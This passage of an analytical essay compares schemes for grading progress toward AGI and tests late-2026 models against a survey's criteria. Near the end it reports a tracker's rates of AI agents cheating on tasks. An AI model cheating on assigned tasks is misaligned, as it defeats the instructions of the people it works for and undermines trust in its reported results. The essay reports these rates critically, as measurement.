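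"A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. It divides ability into ten domains worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Under this definition, a system that gets all 100 points is an AGI. The paper specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed dataset, so testers can use the best questions available at the time.

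GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Those zeros support the survey's criticism of models' memory, and they identify the gap much more precisely than "Level 1" does. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and economic value, and alignment isn't among their domains either.

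The equal weights have attracted criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards, but questions whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90% with equal weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an ordinary average and proposes a measure that depends on how coherent the abilities are.

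Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they publish the separate scores, so readers don't have to rely on the total. A system reaches 100% only if it has no gaps, so the average can't hide a weakness in anything that counts as AGI, though it can in systems that score lower. The score therefore works better as a definition of AGI than as a measure of distance from it, and GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it had covered 57% of the way to AGI.

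Google DeepMind's newer framework gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. Testers would give an AI and a large sample of people the same broad set of unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then plot where the AI falls among the people on each faculty.

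Their human sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. Levels of AGI uses skilled adults, who are harder to match, so "50th percentile" means different things in DeepMind's two schemes.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would show that it can match at least half of the sample. That's true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be below the median on all ten. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half, and most people would beat the system on at least one faculty.

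The framework leaves values, attitudes to risk, response speed and creativity for separate evaluation. It also tests a system together with its built-in tools, which suits modern AI but means that a model can seem more intelligent when someone gives it a calculator. The largest limitation is that nobody can complete a profile without good tests, which Burnell and colleagues say are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The profiles they plot are all of hypothetical systems.

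### Putting numbers on self-improvement

None of these schemes helps much with the survey's Level 3, which depends on self-evolution. Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to measure self-evolution directly. Its scale, named after one that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use, runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 ("Full AGI") to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

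Ten measures, such as planning, memory, tool use and value for money, combine into one capability index, *C*. If *R* is the total resources the AI has used, the self-improvement coefficient is κ = d*C*/d*R*, the capability gained for each extra unit of resources. Because κ is measured against resources instead of time, an AI doesn't look better at improving itself just because its owner supplies resources faster.

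Numerical thresholds define the AAI levels. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep κ above zero for seven days in at least one domain. It must also keep 80% of its original capability for a week, without human repairs, while websites and software change around it. AAI-3, or "Baby AGI", requires κ to exceed a set threshold in several domains, and the system must find and install a new kind of tool by itself. AAI-4 also requires the system to match human professionals across all the task families, at a cost competitive with that of expert teams.

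Chojecki also has a sensible way to check that an improvement is real and that the AI made it. In one example, an AI adds a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unmodified copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so only 0.04 of the gain counts. Testers then remove the index, and the gain should disappear if the index caused it. Finally, they multiply the 0.04 by the share of the proposing, building and checking that the AI did itself. If that share is 90%, the AI gets credit for 0.036.

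The survey would benefit from borrowing Chojecki's share. Its own criterion, "without any human intervention", is all or nothing, whereas the share can record cases where AI does much of the work of improving AI while people still direct it. Chojecki also expects self-improvement to begin well before full AGI, while Feng and colleagues put it at the last level. Chojecki's order seems more plausible, because a system doesn't need to surpass people at everything before it can tune its own software.

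The mathematics has problems, though. *C* is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes a root. This stops high scores from hiding a low one, but a single zero makes the whole index zero. Applied with equal weights to GPT-5's ten domain scores, it would give 0% instead of 57%. One point out of ten for storing memories would raise that to about 49%. Chojecki's own example, which uses invented numbers, doesn't follow the formula. It gives an agent that scores zero for self-revision an index of 0.40, the plain average of its scores.

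A second problem is that *C* can't exceed 1, so κ can't stay above a fixed threshold forever. The invented system closest to AAI-3 has an index of 0.59 and gains 0.012 per unit of resources. At that rate it would reach 1 after about 34 units. Its κ would then have to fall to zero, so a perfect system would fail the gate for sustained improvement. Chojecki notes that there is less room for gains near the maximum and offers a rescaled version of κ, but keeps the original definition for the gates.

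Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will reach superintelligence with a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes that every score below its threshold keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate. Given that assumption, the result is obvious, since a score that gains at least 0.01 per unit of resources will rise from 0.7 to 0.9 within 20 units. The theorem doesn't settle whether real systems keep improving like that or slow down, which is what people disagree about.

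No real system has a grade on this scale, because Chojecki describes the test suite without releasing any tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which appeared the following month, replaces the single index with a separate score for each family of tasks, takes the worst result within each family, and sets thresholds for those results. This removes the problem of averaging, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

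### Where AlphaGo and GPT-4 belong

AlphaGo and GPT-4 illustrate the differences. AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any human but does nothing else, while GPT-4 can attempt nearly any task in text, though often not very well.

| Scheme | AlphaGo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The survey | Level 2 in the text, at most Level 1 by the table | Level 1 |
| Levels of AGI | Virtuoso Narrow AI | Emerging AGI |
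| OpenAI's stages | No place | Chatbot, the first stage |
| Ten-domain score | None published, probably close to 0% | 27% |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | No published profile | No published profile |
| Kardashev-style scale | No clear place | Probably AAI-1, if it runs as an agent |

Because of the survey's inconsistency over Go, its text puts AlphaGo's speciality a level above GPT-4. Levels of AGI handles the pair best. It gives AlphaGo the higher grade for performance and GPT-4 the wider scope, and doesn't have to say which is ahead. (Strictly, Morris and colleagues graded ChatGPT and similar models as of September 2023, and found them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things.)

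AlphaGo doesn't fit well into most of the other schemes. It can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't reach OpenAI's first stage, and it would fail nearly all the tests in the ten-domain score because it can't read the questions. A scale for general intelligence can reasonably leave out a Go program. GPT-4's place on the Kardashev-style scale is an inference from the description of AAI-1, which mentions AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop with access to tools.

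### Objections to grading AGI

Even DeepMind's grid may be too coarse. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality instead of the grid's two, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they would grade a system by how many tasks it masters and how varied those tasks are. This would help distinguish AlphaGo from a system that does all of one profession's work and nothing else, since the grid classes both as narrow.

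Morris and colleagues concede much of this. They don't specify which tasks count, or what proportion a system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are also bad at some things and are still generally intelligent. They suggest a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. A system would no longer qualify for a level if testers found several tasks that people can typically do but it can't.

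Someone then has to decide which tasks to add. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Levels of AGI for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that wrote the scheme. Google DeepMind would therefore be helping to choose the tests for its own models. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by asking for independent third parties to audit the tasks and the results. Of the schemes compared here, the objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's stages, because the company both wrote the scale and announced its own position on it.

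A more basic objection is to treating AGI as the goal. Morris and colleagues call an AGI benchmark a valuable "north-star goal" for AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) disagrees, and collects conflicting definitions of AGI, from flexible and reliable intelligence to outdoing the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. If researchers don't agree on what AGI is, measuring the distance to it means little. This is a serious problem for the survey's three levels, which only make sense as steps towards Ultimate AGI. It matters less for a profile of separate abilities, since a hospital choosing an AI would still want to know that its memory is poor, however AGI is defined.

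## How was the survey received, and how has it held up?

The survey attracted some attention at first. Three days after the preprint appeared, Kejriwal (2024) called it "provocative" in *Musing 40*, an issue of his newsletter *AI Scientist*. DAIR.AI, which publishes short summaries of AI papers, described it as "an opinion paper". That description fits the levels and the roadmap, though most of the survey reviews other people's research. Its strongest endorsement has been publication in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). An editor judged it fit to publish after peer review, but we can't infer from that whether anyone involved found the three levels convincing.

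### Who uses the three levels?

Few papers, if any, seem to have graded a system with the survey's three levels or criticised them in detail. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), a review of AI that acts through a body such as a robot's, apparently cites the survey for the view that embodiment belongs in the definition of AGI. That's a fair reading, since the survey's definition covers real-world tasks. But the review doesn't build on the survey's levels and sets out five of its own, modelled on those used for self-driving cars.

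Researchers who want a scale usually choose Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI over the survey's three levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* starts from DeepMind's scale when discussing generality, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as the leading example of its kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses it to describe autonomy. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) review about ten definitions from companies and researchers, including DeepMind's, but leave out the survey.

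This is probably partly because DeepMind's scheme came first and came from a famous laboratory. It is also easier to apply, because its grades have at least rough thresholds.

The authors planned to update the survey every year, according to SourcePulse's *AGI-survey by ulab-uiuc*, but no 2025 or 2026 edition seems to have appeared. They also maintain a public reading list on the code-sharing site GitHub and invite additions. When SourcePulse recorded its figures, the list had 360 stars (a rough count of interested users), had last changed four months earlier and had received no proposed additions in the previous month. The SourcePulse page is undated but gives the project's age as two years, so it probably dates from 2026.

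TMLR allows changes to accepted papers only in exceptional cases, so the authors would need to post a new preprint or write a new paper to update the survey.

### What changed between the two versions

The survey's one substantial revision, in October 2024, mostly toned down its claims about speed. The clearest example is a chart of the percentage of human activities in which AI has surpassed people, from the 1970s to GPT-4 and the video generator Sora.

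This was the first figure in the preprint. Feng and colleagues plotted the percentage on a logarithmic scale, described the trend as exponential, and said the chart gave people "a realistic basis" for imagining the arrival of AGI. In the caption, they acknowledged that the numbers came from their own "heuristic estimations".

Any figure for the percentage of human activities at which AI has surpassed people is probably a guess, because calculating it would require a list of all human activities and a rule for counting them. Board games could count as one activity or a thousand, which would change the result. The percentage also can't grow exponentially for long. If it started at 10% and doubled every two years, it would pass 100% in under seven years.

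The published version places the chart near the end of the roadmap, among open questions. It now describes the trend only as "fast" and turns the preprint's heading, "AGI is Within Closer Reach than Ever", into a question. The main text adds that the claim rests on the authors' estimation, but the new caption drops the phrase "heuristic estimations", so a reader who looks only at the chart gets less warning than before. The authors still predict that AI will overtake people at "an unprecedented speed".

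The authors also toned down the passage on coding AI. Its heading in the preprint described Ultimate AGI as "within easy reach", but the new heading uses the phrase "bridging the gap". They did not change the wording of the 17 criteria or resolve the contradictions between the text and the table. Neither version explains the revisions. Reviewers may have asked for them, or the authors may have changed their minds.

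### The workshop poll

Feng and colleagues also report a poll of researchers at the Vienna workshop. Of the 138 who answered, 37% thought AGI was more than 20 years away, though nearly everyone expected it eventually.

The 138 respondents had chosen to spend a day at a workshop about AGI, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers, and some of those present may not have answered. Attendance could bias the 37% in either direction, since such a workshop attracts both enthusiasts and people who want to argue with them. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

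The authors suggest that answers varied because people who expected AGI within a year or two thought current systems needed only small improvements, while those who expected to wait over 20 years doubted the whole approach or thought a fundamental advance was missing. That may be right, but respondents may also have defined AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differing definitions. Some forecasters mean human-level ability across most tasks, and others mean AI that transforms the economy, for instance by making it grow ten times as fast, so two researchers could expect the same technology in 2030 and still answer the poll differently.

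### What the speakers predicted

The same difficulty affects the speakers' forecasts. Oriol Vinyals defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can, but he then cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria for the first AGI included the robotic skill to assemble a model car.

Vinyals also cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2009 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg has since raised his estimate above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

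Legg's new forecast is much bolder than his 2009 one, though the two look alike. In 2009 he gave a 50% chance over about 19 years, and by late November 2026 only 13 months of that period remained. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 3.6% a year, or roughly 4% for the last 13 months. Legg presumably expected most of the chance to fall near the end, so 4% is too low an estimate of his old view. Even so, raising it to 65% takes a lot of confidence in recent progress. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than what he had in mind in 2009.

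Yejin Choi made two forecasts, which she called "cringe speculations". She gave a 30% chance that within three years, by May 2027, about 30% of people would regard some language-only AI as close enough to AGI. Some people already hold that view. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated along these lines, and that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claims GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. But these examples don't show that 30% of people agree, and leading models now handle images as well as language, so they aren't language-only. Choi also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming testers would require it to work autonomously over long periods.

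Andrew Gordon Wilson was the most sceptical. He thought AGI for scientific discovery might be more than 100 years away, if that meant an algorithm that could propose a theory like general relativity. Yoshua Bengio gave the widest range, from a few years to a few decades, and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to work on safety urgently.

None of these forecasts has been proven wrong yet, partly because most of them are hard to disprove. Wilson's looks the most likely to fail, because AI has since made discoveries in mathematics much sooner than a century-long wait would suggest, although solving a known problem is different from proposing a new theory of gravity. Bengio said the AI of 2024 lacked the reasoning, planning and common sense that AGI would need, but it is now much harder to argue that AI lacks reasoning.

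### Grading the models of late 2026

The strongest public models of late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the 17 criteria are enough to show the problem with grading these models.

| Criterion | Required from | Do the best models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows human instructions accurately | Level 1 | Some may, depending on the threshold |
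| Adapts to new situations with minimal human help | Level 2 | Largely, in puzzles |
| Surpasses humans in real-world scenarios | Level 2 | In some software work |
| Uses data, power and computation efficiently | Level 2 | The wording allows no verdict |
| Shows creativity and innovation | Level 3 | Yes, in mathematics |
| Self-evolves without human intervention | Level 3 | No |

**New situations.** ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

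That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The survey's criterion allows only "minimal human intervention", so Astra's result on the adapted setup meets it only if adapting the setup doesn't count as more than that.

Verdicts in this area go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Fletcher and Khan wrote that LLMs "struggle badly" with unfamiliar abstract problems. They cited scores of zero for plain LLMs and single digits for reasoning systems on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test. Astra now scores 95.8% on it. Their broader objection has held up better. They argue that benchmarks test "closed worlds", while human intelligence is clearest when goals conflict and information is missing. A game with hidden rules is closer to those conditions than an exam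 is, but it still has rules and a way to win.

**Real-world work.** METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

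This is strong evidence that AI surpasses people at some real work, but not that it has reached Level 2, because METR's tasks are largely software and the 27-hour tasks have answers that someone can check. A model that succeeds half the time also has about a 3% chance of completing five such tasks in a row, if its failures are independent. Level 2 requires removing human checks, and an employer would need a far more reliable model to do that.

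A threshold would help here, and Fletcher and Khan describe one from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. In his test, an AI passes for a job when an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

**Creativity.** In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Finding a counterexample can take more persistence than imagination, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

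This clearly shows creativity and innovation. The physicists' impression that AI is worse at choosing problems than at solving them limits the claim, but the criterion doesn't include choosing problems. So the best models meet a Level 3 criterion while still falling short on Level 2 criteria. The survey's table places creativity after the ability to surpass people in real-world scenarios, but in mathematics creativity came first.

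**Self-evolution.** The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

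Helping people do research twice as fast is still not self-evolution "without human intervention", so the models fail the criterion. Coding AI has become very good and Level 3 hasn't followed, which counts against the preprint's "just around the corner" claim. Today's systems may not yet be the "advanced code machine" the preprint describes, but it gives no way to tell. The published version replaced this with a weaker claim, that coding AI could significantly accelerate progress, which fits METR's finding well.

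Following instructions is only a Level 1 criterion, so the survey assumes that even GPT-4 meets it. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

An agent that cheats in half its runs doesn't follow instructions accurately on any reasonable reading. Grok 4.7 would therefore not reach even Level 1, though it is almost certainly more capable than GPT-4. Astra's 0.8% rate is harder to judge. It might be fine for drafting emails, but someone who gave the model 1,000 such tasks could expect about eight cases of cheating. Cheating is also only one way to disobey, so a model with a low cheating rate could still fail the criterion.

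The workshop's panel had called safety the biggest remaining hurdle and thought developing AGI wouldn't be viable without it. So far, developers have built much more capable models without getting rid of behaviour like this.

**Efficiency.** Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's answers to their physics problems cost under $3 each on average, while a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. This shows that the model is cheap to use, but the criterion is whether its developers used data, power and computation efficiently to build it. Full training records wouldn't settle that either without a threshold to compare them with. A model might use far more electricity than a human brain but far less than last year's model would have needed for the same result.

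If a model must meet every criterion to reach a level, the best models of late 2026 are at most at Level 1, where the survey placed GPT-4.
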